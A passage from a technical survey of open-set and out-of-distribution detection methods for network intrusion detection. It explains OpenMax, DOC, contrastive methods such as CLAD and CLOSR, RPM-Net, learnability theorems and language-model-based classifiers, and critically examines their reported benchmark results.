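| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
| Messages from 15 newsgroups | Messages from five other newsgroups | 65% | 0.75 |
| Words in newspaper articles | Words in weblogs | 93% | 0.61 |

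The digit classifier was 91% confident on average about pure noise, but it was usually even more confident about real digits. Its probabilities are therefore misleading as measures of confidence but still useful for ranking inputs. The newsgroup test is the most like a held-out-family test because it removes some classes from a single dataset, and its AUROC is much lower than those for unrelated images. The weblog test, which uses a new source of text rather than a new class, has the weakest result. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that its examples are unusually close to the training data.

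Bendale and Boult (2015) argue in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that a probability threshold rejects uncertain inputs, but that only a small fraction of unknown inputs are uncertain. The threshold also does not limit open-space risk, because softmax probabilities can keep rising far from the training data.

A variant called the energy score avoids one weakness of softmax by using the class scores before they are converted to probabilities. In its simplest form, it is the logarithm of exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₖ), and the detector rejects inputs with a low value. The two flows that had identical softmax probabilities in the earlier example would get 4.1 and −5.9. This rule instead assumes that unknown inputs have low scores for every class, which ordinary training does not enforce.

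### Distance to known examples

A distance rule usually measures how far an input is from the training data in a network's embedding space. After training the network on the known classes, a researcher averages the embeddings of each class to get its centre. The detector embeds each new flow, finds the nearest centre, and rejects the flow if the distance exceeds a threshold. Many methods use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a class spreads in each direction. If a class has a standard deviation of 0.5 along one axis and 2 along another, an input 2 units from the centre is four standard deviations away if it lies along the first axis, but only one if it lies along the second.

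A nearest-neighbour rule stores the training embeddings and measures an input's distance to, say, the fifth-closest one. This works better than measuring the distance to the class centre when a class is made up of several groups. Suppose benign traffic contains web browsing around (0, 0) and an equal number of backups around (10, 0). The class centre is then at (5, 0), where there is no traffic. A centre rule gives a flow at that point a distance of 0 and accepts it, while a nearest-neighbour rule gives it a distance of about 5.

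If the detector uses only the closest example and a threshold of *r*, it accepts nothing in open space under the stricter definition above. This holds in the embedding but not necessarily in the original features. A network that learned to separate floods from office traffic by packet rate alone may give similar embeddings to all flows with similar rates, whatever their other features.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that distance methods assume unknown inputs are geometrically separate from known ones. The training data cannot confirm this assumption because they contain only known inputs.

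### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax to add an "unknown" class to an existing neural network without training it on unknown inputs. OpenMax replaces the softmax step and uses the scores that the network computes just before that step.

Preparation takes three steps for each known class:

1. Collect the score vectors of all training examples that the network classified correctly, and average them.
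2. Measure the distance from each of those vectors to the average.
3. Take the largest distances, 20 in the original experiments, and fit a Weibull distribution to them.

The Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest or smallest values in a sample. Here it converts a distance *D* into a probability that the input is an outlier:

*F*(*D*) = 1 − exp(−((*D* − *a*) / *b*)*ᶜ*) for *D* > *a*, and 0 otherwise.

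The fit sets the starting point *a*, the scale *b* and the shape *c*. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, the outlier probability is 0 for an input at a distance of 2 and about 0.9 for one at 3.5.

For a new input, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and revises the top *m*. It multiplies the score of the class in position *i* by the weight

*w*ᵢ = 1 − ((*m* − *i*) / *m*) × *F*ᵢ(*D*ᵢ),

so the score falls most if the class ranks high and the input is far from that class's average. The amounts removed add up to the score of the unknown class. A softmax over all classes, including the new one, then gives the final probabilities. The algorithm as printed in the paper has 1 − *F* in place of *F*, which would penalise inputs close to the average, but the accompanying text describes weights that use *F*.

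The next table applies this with *m* = 3 to a flow whose scores would give the benign class a softmax probability of 0.94. The flow is an outlier for all three classes, though slightly less so for benign.

| | Benign | Denial of service | Port scan | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 4 | 1 | 0 | |
| Outlier probability *F* | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | |
| Weight | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1 | |
| Revised score | 1.60 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.73 |
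| Final probability | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.66 |

OpenMax rejects this flow because "unknown" is the most probable class. If the flow had been close to the benign average, with *F* = 0 for that class, benign would have kept a probability of 0.93. OpenMax also rejects an input if its highest final probability falls below a threshold. The calculation works as intended only if the leading scores are positive, because a weight below 1 raises a negative score towards zero.

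Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object. The test set had 50,000 images from known classes, 15,000 from unknown classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns that a network classifies with high confidence although people see no object in them. Accuracy was about 4.3% better than with the best softmax threshold. However, half of the inputs to be rejected were fooling images, and OpenMax was especially good at rejecting those, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it rejects real objects from new classes.

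Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk measured in the space of class scores. An image of a new kind of shark may still get nearly the same scores as one of a known kind, and they report that OpenMax is unlikely to reject such close variants.

### One classifier for each class

*DOC* (Deep Open Classification; Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) removed the requirement that class probabilities add up to one by giving each known class its own yes-or-no output. For example, the output for port scans is trained with port scans as positive examples and every other known class as negative. The outputs are independent, so all of them can be low for the same input.

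Each class also gets its own threshold. Shu and colleagues take the probabilities that a class's output assigns to its own training examples, which should be close to 1. They add a mirror image of each value on the other side of 1, so that 0.95 gains a partner at 1.05, and compute the standard deviation *σ* of the combined set. The threshold is

*t* = max(0.5, 1 − 3*σ*).

If three training port scans get port-scan probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, *σ* is about 0.065 and the threshold is 0.81. DOC rejects an input if every class probability is below its threshold, and otherwise returns the class with the highest probability. It therefore rejects a flow as unknown if the port-scan probability is 0.7 and the other probabilities are lower, although it would have accepted the flow with a threshold of 0.5.

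DOC uses the other known classes as negative examples for each output. Scheirer and colleagues had already criticised relying on known classes this way in support vector machines, because a boundary that separates one class from the known alternatives need not separate it from anything else. A higher threshold moves DOC's boundary closer to the known examples but leaves the accepted region open on their far side, where the probability keeps rising towards 1.

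Shu and colleagues compared the methods on messages from 20 newsgroups. They trained on some of the groups and tested on all of them, with "unknown" as an additional class.

| Share of groups in training | OpenMax | DOC with a threshold of 0.5 | DOC with fitted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35.7 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| 50% | 59.9 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| 75% | 76.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 |

The figures are macro F1 scores in percent. Fitted thresholds raised scores most when most of the groups were unknown, and lowered them slightly when most were known. *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (2018) similarly found that fitted thresholds greatly improve rejection but may lower accuracy on known classes. OpenMax ran with default settings its designers had chosen for images, so poor tuning may explain part of the large gap.

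### Reconstruction and separate novelty detectors

A reconstruction rule rejects a flow if an autoencoder's reconstruction error is above a threshold, and otherwise a classifier names the class. Anomaly detectors use the same error, but here the autoencoder is trained on known attacks as well as benign flows. The rule assumes, as Garov and Chaudhuri describe it, that the encoder and decoder treat known and unknown inputs differently. The blind spots that Bouman and Heskes found in autoencoders show that this assumption can fail even far from the training data. Adding more known classes could also make the problem worse, since an autoencoder that can reconstruct varied traffic may reconstruct new traffic too. A method that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested, which adds reconstruction quality to a classifier, beat the maximum softmax probability on some tasks but not all.

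More generally, any novelty detector can filter inputs before they reach a classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues call such a filter a separated rejector. The detector learns what known inputs look like, regardless of class, and passes an input to the classifier only if the input's score is acceptable. An operator can add the filter to an existing classifier without retraining it, and can always tell which part of the system made a decision.

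The filter cannot reject an input for ambiguity because it has no access to the classifier's output. Hendrickx and colleagues add that, without this access, the filter cannot learn from the classifier's mistakes and so often rejects less effectively. Geng and colleagues object that merging all known classes into one discards the information that distinguishes them, which leads to poor performance. They also cite evidence that modeling each class separately detects novelty rather badly.

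### Working without unknown examples

None of these rules is trained on examples of the classes it must reject. Researchers can add a background class of miscellaneous inputs, and Garov and Chaudhuri note that training on such outliers often improves detection. But a background class covers only the inputs they chose to include. Geng and colleagues call these "known unknowns", and call those that appear only after training "unknown unknowns".

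Examples of unknown inputs can still influence a method through the choice of its settings. Bendale and Boult used a sample of unknown images to choose the number of distances in the Weibull fit, the number of classes to revise and the probability threshold. Shu and colleagues criticise the need for such examples, and kept unknown classes out of the data they used to tune DOC. A method tuned on one kind of unknown input may be worse at rejecting another.

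Tests, like the held-out-family test, have to use known classes as stand-ins for unknown ones, and Scheirer and colleagues recommend varying how many.

### When rejection is learnable

With enough examples, a classifier for known classes can approach the best accuracy that its type of model allows, whatever the data look like. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask whether the same is true of a model that must also reject unknown inputs. They treat open-set recognition as out-of-distribution detection with more than one known class.

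Their analysis considers a collection of possible situations, each of which combines one distribution of known inputs with one of unknown inputs. A learning algorithm *A* receives *n* training examples, all from known classes, and picks a model from a fixed family. If a share *π* of test inputs is unknown, a model *h* has the total error

*R*(*h*) = (1 − *π*) × (error on known inputs) + *π* × (error on unknown inputs).

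The problem is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

average of [*R*(*A*'s choice) − lowest *R* in the family] ≤ *ε*(*n*)

in every situation in the collection, where the average is over training sets and *ε*(*n*) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The algorithm does not have to be perfect, only to approach the best model in its family. But it must do so without being told which situation it is in.

| Situations in the collection | Learnable? | Main conditions |
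|---|---|---|
| All possible ones | No | The family contains more than one way to divide inputs into known and unknown |
| At least one where known and unknown inputs overlap | No | *π* can take any value below 1; the family can reach zero error on known inputs alone and on unknown inputs alone |
| All those without overlap, infinitely many possible inputs | No | The models are standard neural networks |
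| All those without overlap, finitely many possible inputs | Yes | The network is large enough |
| Finitely many distributions of known inputs | Only if one model is nearly optimal for the known inputs and for every kind of unknown input that may accompany them | The feature space is bounded |
| A gap of more than *τ* between known and unknown inputs | Yes | The family is suitable and the feature space is closed and bounded |

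A small example shows why overlap between known and unknown traffic is a problem. Suppose there are only three kinds of flow, A, B and C. Known traffic is half A and half B, while unknown traffic is half B and half C. Only B is hard to decide. If *π* is the share of flows that are unknown, accepting B gives a total error of *π*/2, and rejecting it gives (1 − *π*)/2. When 10% of flows are unknown, accepting B is better, with an error of 5% against 45%. When 90% are unknown, the figures are reversed. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both, even with unlimited examples.

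More surprisingly, detection is also not learnable over all situations without overlap between known and unknown inputs. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and a new input in one of these gaps could be an unusual known input or an unknown one, since the training data are consistent with both. Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened this result by showing that it holds without the restriction on the family of models, even if the number of examples needed can differ from one situation to another.

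They also proved that a nearest-neighbour rule works if the algorithm is given, in advance, a distance *τ* smaller than the gap. The rule accepts every input within *τ* of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, and it wrongly rejects fewer known inputs as training examples accumulate. If the region of known inputs also has a known maximum size, the same number of examples is enough in every situation.

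In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, a performance measure that depends on neither a threshold nor the share of unknown inputs.

### What the theorems mean in practice

Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work in every setting. A claim that a detector can reject any unseen attack therefore needs an assumption about what unseen attacks look like. The rules above rely on such assumptions, which a researcher cannot check with known traffic alone.

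An impossibility result means that every algorithm fails in at least one situation in the collection. That situation may never occur on a real network, so the theorems do not show that a particular detector will miss a particular attack. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may do well because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties that the worst cases lack. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection with several known classes may sometimes be learnable despite overlap.

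The positive results are also easy to overstate. One covers the case where only finitely many inputs are possible, which seems to apply to network flows because computers store each feature with limited precision. But one algorithm that succeeds in that case memorises the known inputs and rejects everything else. It would need to see nearly every benign flow that could occur, which is infeasible with dozens of features. The result for a known gap is more practical, but nobody can measure the gap to an attack that does not exist yet.

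Fang and colleagues distinguish "far" unknown inputs, which differ from known ones in both meaning and style, from "near" ones, which are similar in either respect. If the known inputs are photographs of ten kinds of object, handwritten digits are far and photographs of other objects are near. Their theory supports detecting far inputs under the stated conditions, but they describe the near case as an open question because known and unknown inputs may overlap in some of these tasks. A held-out attack family is closer to the near case in one respect, because it comes from the same network and the same flow meter as the known traffic.

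Overlap also depends on the features. Flow records leave out the content, so a benign conversation and an unseen attack can have identical records. When they do, no rejection rule that uses only those records can tell them apart. More training data would not help, but a feature that differs between the two could.

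## How open-set detectors perform on network traffic

Researchers developed most rejection rules on images and text, where a new class is often clearly different from the old ones. On network traffic, results with the same rules range from near-perfect to barely better than chance. Much of this variation comes from which attacks researchers held out and how they measured success.

### Early tests with borrowed methods

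Cruz, Coleman and colleagues (2017), in *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization*, ran an early open-set test on the KDD Cup 1999 data. Their models had to name the individual attack type instead of its family, so types that appear only in the test data counted as unknown, although they belong to known families. Removing duplicates left 1,074,974 training records and 77,216 test records.

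One study compared two support vector machines that convert a record's position into a probability in different ways. The ordinary version uses a curve that keeps rising with distance from the decision boundary, so it can assign a probability near 1 to a record far from all training data. The W-SVM uses Weibull distributions instead, and its probabilities fall to zero far from the training examples.

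Without rejection, the ordinary version was right about 91.1% of the test records and the W-SVM about 90.1%. When both rejected records with low probabilities, they tied at 91.5%. Known types made up over 95% of the test, so even perfect rejection could have added fewer than five points. Cruz and colleagues therefore weighted the two kinds of record separately:

score = (1 − *w*) × accuracy on known types + *w* × accuracy on unknown types.

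Suppose one model correctly classifies 92% of known records and 10% of unknown ones, while another correctly classifies 91% and 30%. The first scores one point higher when *w*, the weight on unknown records, is 0, but the second scores higher, 86.7% to 86.3%, when *w* is 0.07. In the real test, the W-SVM also overtook the competing model at a weight of about 7%. Cruz and colleagues considered the data too old to support conclusions about modern networks and presented the result as a check on the theory.

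Corsini and Yang (2023), in *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, tested six methods from other fields on flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They trained a small neural network on benign traffic and three attacks, then tested it on most of the remaining attacks, and repeated this with three different sets of training attacks. They set each threshold to reject 5% of known validation traffic.

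Three of the methods were maximum softmax probability, distance to class centres, and distance to the 25th-nearest training example of the predicted class. A fourth, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same flow through the neural network many times with random units switched off, and rejects the flow if the outputs vary too much. The last two, ODIN and a version of the Mahalanobis distance, first shift each input slightly towards its most likely class, because this has a stronger effect on known images than on unknown ones.

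| Method | Trained on FTP password guessing and two floods | Trained on SSH password guessing and two floods | Trained on two floods and a botnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 83.9% | 59.5% | 64.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 48.1% | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 33.9% | 65.1% | 61.3% |
| ODIN | 20.6% | 51.4% | 58.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.7% | 32.3% | 33.4% |
| Class centres | 9.5% | 25.4% | 17.9% |

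The figures are the shares of unknown attack flows that each method rejected. ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance did worse than the plain softmax rule, even though both beat it on images and Corsini and Yang had tuned them on a few unknown attacks. Corsini and Yang suspect that changing every input value by the same small amount works better for pixels, which all share one range, than for flow features, whose ranges differ.

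Results for individual attacks varied much more than these totals. The softmax rule rejected no botnet flows in either test where the botnet was unknown, while the nearest-neighbour rule rejected at least 97%. The nearest-neighbour rule rejected only 1% of the flows from a slow denial-of-service tool when the training data included FTP password guessing, but it rejected all of them with either of the other training sets. The two attacks probably produced similar flows in this dataset. Corsini and Yang left out the Infiltration attack because neither the network nor the rejection methods handled it well, which makes the totals look better.

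Merging all attacks into one class during training lowered the share of unknown attack flows that the nearest-neighbour rule rejected from 60–84% to 50–73%. Learning to tell attacks apart apparently gives the network an embedding in which new attacks stand out more.

The methods often caught different attacks, so Corsini and Yang combined them and rejected a flow if any of 12 detectors did. This caught between 93% and 99% of unknown attack flows, including attacks from CIC-IDS2017, but the share of benign validation flows rejected rose from 5% to as much as 36%. A smaller combination of three detectors caught between 92% and 97% with about half as many false alarms.

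The detectors rejected nearly all the CIC-IDS2017 attacks as unknown, including those made with tools from the training data. They also rejected over 70% of that dataset's benign traffic, because they were responding to the change of network rather than to new kinds of attack.

### CLAD: learning benign traffic with attacks as contrast

Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues designed the method in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (January 2026) specifically for network flows, to combine a classifier's accuracy with an anomaly detector's independence from known attacks.

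CLAD (Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection) trains a network on pairs of examples, pulling the embeddings of similar examples together and pushing those of dissimilar ones apart. Contrastive learning usually treats every class equally, so the network learns a cluster for each known attack as well as one for benign traffic. CLAD instead starts every comparison from a benign flow. It pulls other benign flows towards that flow and pushes attacks away from it, but never compares one attack with another.

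The network gives every embedding a length of one, so only the direction matters. For two embeddings at an angle *θ*, the distance is

*d* = (1 − cos *θ*) / 2,

which is 0 for the same direction, 0.5 for a right angle and 1 for opposite directions. The loss for one benign flow is

average of *d*² over the other benign flows + average of (1 − *d*)² over the attack flows.

Another benign flow at an angle of 37° has a distance of 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the first average. An attack at a right angle adds 0.25 to the second average, and an attack in the opposite direction adds nothing. Training therefore pulls benign flows close together and pushes known attacks toward the opposite direction.

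After training, Wilkie and colleagues average the benign embeddings to find the centre of the bundle. A new flow's anomaly score is −cos *θ*, where *θ* is now its angle to that centre. The method assumes that benign embeddings follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a normal distribution on the surface of a sphere. It makes no such assumption about attacks.

Wilkie and colleagues argue that this frees the model from the closed-world assumption, since it describes only benign traffic. This is true of the scoring rule but less true of the training, because known attacks still determine which features the network uses to separate benign flows from everything else. A feature that distinguishes only unseen attacks may therefore have little effect on the embedding.

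### CLOSR: a separate space for each class

CLAD gives one score for "not benign" and cannot name an attack. CLOSR, Contrastive Learning for Open-Set Recognition, extends it to several classes. A shared network processes each flow, and a separate linear projection for each known class maps the result onto that class's own sphere. Training applies the CLAD loss on every sphere, treating that sphere's class as CLAD treats benign traffic and contrasting it with all other classes. For example, training on the port-scan sphere bundles port scans together and moves benign flows and floods to the opposite side.

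For a new flow, CLOSR computes the cosine *s*ⱼ of its angle to the class centre on each sphere *j*. A softmax over these cosines gives class probabilities *p*ⱼ, and the unknown score is

−(*p*₁*s*₁² + … + *p*ₖ*s*ₖ²).

The score runs from −1 to 0, and CLOSR rejects flows that score above a threshold.

| | Benign | Denial of service | Port scan | Unknown score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known port scan: cosine | −0.90 | −0.95 | 0.98 | −0.94 |
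| Known port scan: probability | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.77 | |
| Unseen attack: cosine | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Unseen attack: probability | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.36 | |

With a threshold of −0.5, CLOSR would assign the first of these invented flows to a known class and reject the second. The reasoning is that training never fixed a place for unseen attacks, so their embeddings should point in roughly random directions. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at a right angle to any given centre, so all the cosines are close to zero.

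This assumption may not hold. The formula squares the cosines, so a flow that lies opposite the class centre on every sphere also scores near −1 and counts as known, even though every projection placed it outside its class. Wilkie and colleagues checked the assumption by withholding two attack classes, and found that the embeddings of those attacks spread over many more dimensions than those of known traffic. In the same kind of test, their score reached an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.980 for an energy score.

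### What the CLOSR test measured

Wilkie and colleagues used LYCOS-IDS2017, a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 with 1,789,954 flows in 14 classes. They split each class evenly between the training and test sets, except for Heartbleed and SQL injection, which they used only for testing. They tuned every method by the same procedure and averaged the results over 20 training runs.

| Method | Open-set AUC | Accuracy on known classes |
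|---|---|---|
| CLOSR | 0.974 | 99.5% |
| Separate novelty detector and classifier | 0.801 | 99.7% |
| CROSR (OpenMax with added reconstruction) | 0.748 | 99.5% |
| Siamese network (ordinary contrastive learning) | 0.721 | 99.8% |
| OpenMax | 0.720 | 99.6% |
| DOC | 0.570 | 99.6% |

Open-set AUC is the AUROC for separating unknown flows from known ones. Random guessing would score 0.5, so DOC was only slightly better than chance. The six methods performed almost equally on known traffic, although CLOSR did slightly worse, with a false-positive rate of 0.53% on known classes against 0.07% for the Siamese network. CLOSR's unknown score does not depend on which classifier labels the known classes, so Wilkie and colleagues suggest pairing it with another classifier.

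The open-set results are not broken down by attack. Per-attack results are given for CLAD and the methods compared with it, but those methods only had to separate attacks from benign traffic.

| Model | Training data | AUROC on Heartbleed | AUROC on SQL injection | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAD | Benign and attacks | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Plain neural network | Benign and attacks | 0.072 | 0.996 | 0.534 |
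| Siamese network | Benign and attacks | 0.692 | 0.997 | 0.845 |
| Autoencoder | Benign only | 0.995 | 0.686 | 0.841 |
| Deep SVDD | Benign only | 0.986 | 0.718 | 0.852 |
| Isolation forest | Benign only | 0.955 | 0.722 | 0.838 |

The plain network's mean of 0.534 is close to chance because it averages two opposite results. The network ranked SQL injection above benign traffic almost every time and Heartbleed below it 93% of the time. The training data still contained two attacks related to SQL injection, password guessing and cross-site scripting against web applications, but none related to Heartbleed.

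The anomaly detectors show the reverse pattern. They scored high on Heartbleed, which means that its flows lie far from ordinary traffic in the same features the plain network used. The plain network still missed it, probably because Heartbleed fell far out on the benign side of a boundary learned from other attacks. SQL injection looks much more like normal browsing, and detecting it took some knowledge of similar attacks. CLAD is the only model in the table that did well on both attacks, which is the best evidence for its design.

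However, two attacks are a narrow basis for a general claim, and the release that Engelen and colleagues repaired contains only 11 Heartbleed flows and 12 SQL injection flows. The 20 runs vary the model's training but reuse the same attack flows, so their averages are precise for these flows but provide little evidence about other Heartbleed attacks. With 11 flows, "95% detection" requires catching all of them, so the false-positive rate depends entirely on the flow that is hardest to detect. Wilkie and colleagues held out no port scans, floods or botnet traffic in this test, so it does not show whether CLOSR would catch the families that Zaro's detectors missed.

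Wilkie and colleagues also never set a threshold in the test. They say that an operator would choose one from benign traffic and an acceptable false-positive rate, and they report measures that do not need one. For CLAD, these measures include the false-positive rate at 95% detection, which was 0.7% for Heartbleed and 0.3% for SQL injection. These are good results, but 0.7% still means about 7,000 false alarms per million benign flows, and finding the threshold that gives 95% detection requires the attack flows themselves. For CLOSR, they report no detection rate at any false-positive rate, and a high AUC cannot substitute for one. In the experiment where Bouke and colleagues caught none of 159 unseen attack flows, one of their LightGBM models still had an AUROC of 0.755.

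Another experiment suggests that the threshold would need to be set carefully. Wilkie and colleagues withheld two attack classes and measured each flow's distance from the benign centre as 1 − cos *θ*, which is 1 at a right angle and 2 in the opposite direction. The average distance was 0.004 for benign flows, 0.043 for the withheld attacks and 1.922 for known attacks. A distance of 0.043 corresponds to an angle of only 17°, although the paper describes the withheld attacks as orthogonal to the centre. CLAD still ranked these attacks above most benign traffic because the benign flows lay so close to the centre. A threshold halfway between benign traffic and known attacks would have missed the typical withheld attack, and the spread of the benign distances implies that some benign flows lay further out than that attack.

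### RPM-Net: learning what each class is not

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPM-Net*, approach the problem from the other side. For each known class, their network learns a "reciprocal point", which represents everything that the class is not. Flows of that class should lie far from this point. For an embedding *z* with *m* numbers and a reciprocal point *P*, the distance is

*d*(*z*, *P*) = (squared distance between *z* and *P*) / *m* − cosine of the angle between them.

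RPM-Net assigns a flow to the class whose reciprocal point is furthest away, and rejects the flow if that distance is below a threshold. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the reciprocal point for port scans is (−1, 0). A port scan at (3, 0) has a distance of 16/2 + 1 = 9 from that point. An unfamiliar flow at (0, 1) has a distance of 2/2 − 0 = 1, and the detector rejects it if its distances to the other reciprocal points are also small.

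A second part of the loss penalises known flows that move too far from their own reciprocal point, since the network could otherwise increase the distances without limit. Known classes then settle around the edge of a bounded region, which leaves the middle for unknown traffic. A variant called RPM-Net++ adds a term that rewards tight, well-separated classes. Both versions rely on unseen attacks landing in the middle, which training does not guarantee.

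On CIC-IDS2017, Zhang and colleagues trained on benign traffic, distributed denial of service, the Hulk flood, port scans and FTP password guessing. They used two other classes for validation and four as unknowns, but did not say which. On UNSW-NB15, they trained on benign traffic, Analysis, Backdoors, DoS, Generic and Worms. They used one of the remaining four classes (Exploits, Fuzzers, Reconnaissance and Shellcode) for validation and the other three as unknowns.

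| Method | CIC-IDS2017: AUROC | CIC-IDS2017: average precision | UNSW-NB15: AUROC | UNSW-NB15: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.707 | 0.105 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| ODIN | 0.735 | 0.165 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| Extreme value machine | 0.960 | 0.297 | 0.830 | 0.832 |
| RPM-Net | 0.960 | 0.652 | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| RPM-Net++ | 0.974 | 0.671 | 0.885 | 0.866 |

On CIC-IDS2017, RPM-Net has the same AUROC as the extreme value machine, an older method that fits Weibull distributions around known examples, but more than twice the average precision. Average precision here is the precision of the "unknown" label, averaged over all detection rates. RPM-Net must therefore rank far fewer known flows among the most suspicious ones, where an operator would set the threshold, which makes its advantage more useful than a comparison by AUROC would show.

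Average precision depends on how common unknown flows are in the test, so it cannot be used to compare RPM-Net's performance across the two datasets. The softmax rule had a fairly similar AUROC on both but an average precision of 0.105 on one and 0.787 on the other, which suggests that unknown flows were rare in the first test and common in the second. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for each unknown class, so these averages could hide a failure like the plain network's on Heartbleed. They set the threshold on validation data but do not report the detection rate at that threshold.

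### A neurosymbolic detector that reads payloads

In *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*, Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025) tested ODXU, a detector that classifies single packets by their payloads. It represents each payload as 1,500 bytes and discards the headers. A neural network compresses the bytes to 12 numbers while sorting the packets into clusters, and XGBoost then predicts each packet's class. The detector is "neurosymbolic" because it combines a neural network with XGBoost, whose decision trees people can read as if-then rules.

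ODXU rejects packets when its classification seems unreliable. The simplest measure of reliability is the gap between the two highest class probabilities. Tran and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether XGBoost had made a mistake. One version receives SHAP values, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction.

They held out denial of service on CIC-IDS2017 and Slowloris, a slow denial-of-service attack, on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset from internet-connected devices.

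| Rejection score | Denial of service: AUROC | Denial of service: detected | Slowloris: AUROC | Slowloris: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between top two probabilities | 0.710 | 21.2% | 0.916 | 43.5% |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 0.723 | 21.2% | 0.919 | 46.2% |
| Second model with SHAP values | 0.745 | 14.5% | 0.938 | 59.0% |

The detection rates apply at the threshold where the detector wrongly rejects 5% of known packets, which Tran and colleagues chose to represent operational needs. Rejecting packets at random would catch 5% of attack packets. The second model has a higher AUROC than the simpler scores, and Tran and colleagues conclude that it consistently beats them. At this threshold, however, it caught a third fewer denial-of-service packets than the plain probability gap did.

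The second model learns only from mistakes on known traffic, so it mainly detects ambiguity. That training doesn't teach it to flag new attacks that XGBoost misclassifies with high confidence. The test was also harder than normal traffic in one respect, because Tran and colleagues selected the known packets so that XGBoost had misclassified one in six, compared with about 3% in their main classification test. Misclassified known packets are difficult to tell from unknown ones by uncertainty alone.

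### Whether a language model's prior knowledge helps

The detectors above learn only from their training flows. A large language model was trained on descriptions of many attacks, so it might recognise one that is missing from a particular dataset.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MalRAG*, tested this idea with Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model that they did not train any further. Their system receives flows that an intrusion detector has already flagged, and must either name a known kind of malicious traffic or answer "novel". It works in four steps:

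1. Describe the flow by its payload bytes, its sequence of packet lengths and the gaps between packets.
2. For each of these descriptions, find the five most similar flows in a database of known malicious traffic that uses the same protocol.
3. Discard matches that are too distant by the standards of their own class.
4. Give the language model the flow, the remaining matches with their labels, and instructions for weighing them.

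The database held seven kinds of botnet traffic from the CTU-13 dataset, and the novel attacks came from three other collections. MalRAG scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on a measure that balances accuracy on known and novel traffic, and beat five other methods, including OpenMax.

Most of the system's performance seems to come from the database. Luo and colleagues also ran the system without retrieval, so the language model had to judge each flow using only the flow's raw numbers and the model's own knowledge. On known traffic from three datasets, the F1 score fell from 0.89 to 0.50, from 0.96 to 0.30 and from 0.99 to 0.02. The last dataset has 20 classes, so a random guess would be right about 5% of the time. Results on novel attacks also became much worse. Using other language models changed the results for novel attacks less than those for known ones, which Luo and colleagues attribute to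 the discarding of distant matches. They did not test a variant that replaced the language model with a simple vote among the matches, so the model's own contribution remains unclear.

The novel attacks also came from other networks, which raises the problem that Corsini and Yang found. Luo and colleagues randomised addresses, ports and other identifying fields, but packet lengths and timing still depend on where and how the traffic was recorded. *NetMamba+* (2026), a paper on a model pre-trained on network traffic, has the same problem because its tests take known traffic from a single dataset and unknown applications, attacks and malware from elsewhere. Its best AUROC was 0.98. In both studies, the detectors could have been detecting differences in how the traffic was recorded rather than new attacks, and the tests can't distinguish the two.

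In *Jev-IDS*, Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026) kept the dataset fixed and tested Jev, a general-purpose decision model that TypeSafe AI launched in September 2026. Jev answers predefined questions with probabilities instead of writing text. For each flow, the researchers gave Jev the feature names and values, descriptions of five traffic categories and up to eight labelled examples per category. They asked how likely the flow was to be an attack and which category it belonged to. They gave Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash the same information.

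The test used 2,000 flows from NSL-KDD, of which 874 were normal and 300 came from attack types absent from the training data. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Detector | Labelled data | False-positive rate | Known types detected | New types detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | None | 2.4% | 66.5% | 62.2% |
| Jev | One example per category | 4.9% | 79.0% | 74.7% |
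| Gemini 3.6 Flash | None | 5.9% | 84.2% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | One example per category | 6.6% | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| Random forest | One example per category | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | Full training set | 2.4% | 76.4% | 26.3% |
| Isolation forest | Benign flows only | 2.1% | 64.3% | 57.3% |

Three of these detectors have similar false-positive rates, so they can be compared fairly. Jev without examples caught 62% of the new attack types, the fully trained random forest caught 26%, and the isolation forest, which uses no prior knowledge of attacks, caught 57%. Prior knowledge therefore seems to help a great deal compared with a classifier that has learned the known attacks too narrowly, but only a little compared with the isolation forest.

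The average also masks poor results on new remote-to-local attacks. With labelled examples, Jev caught at most 26% of them and Gemini at most 7%. Most detectors in the 1998 evaluation, from which these data derive, did poorly on the same family.

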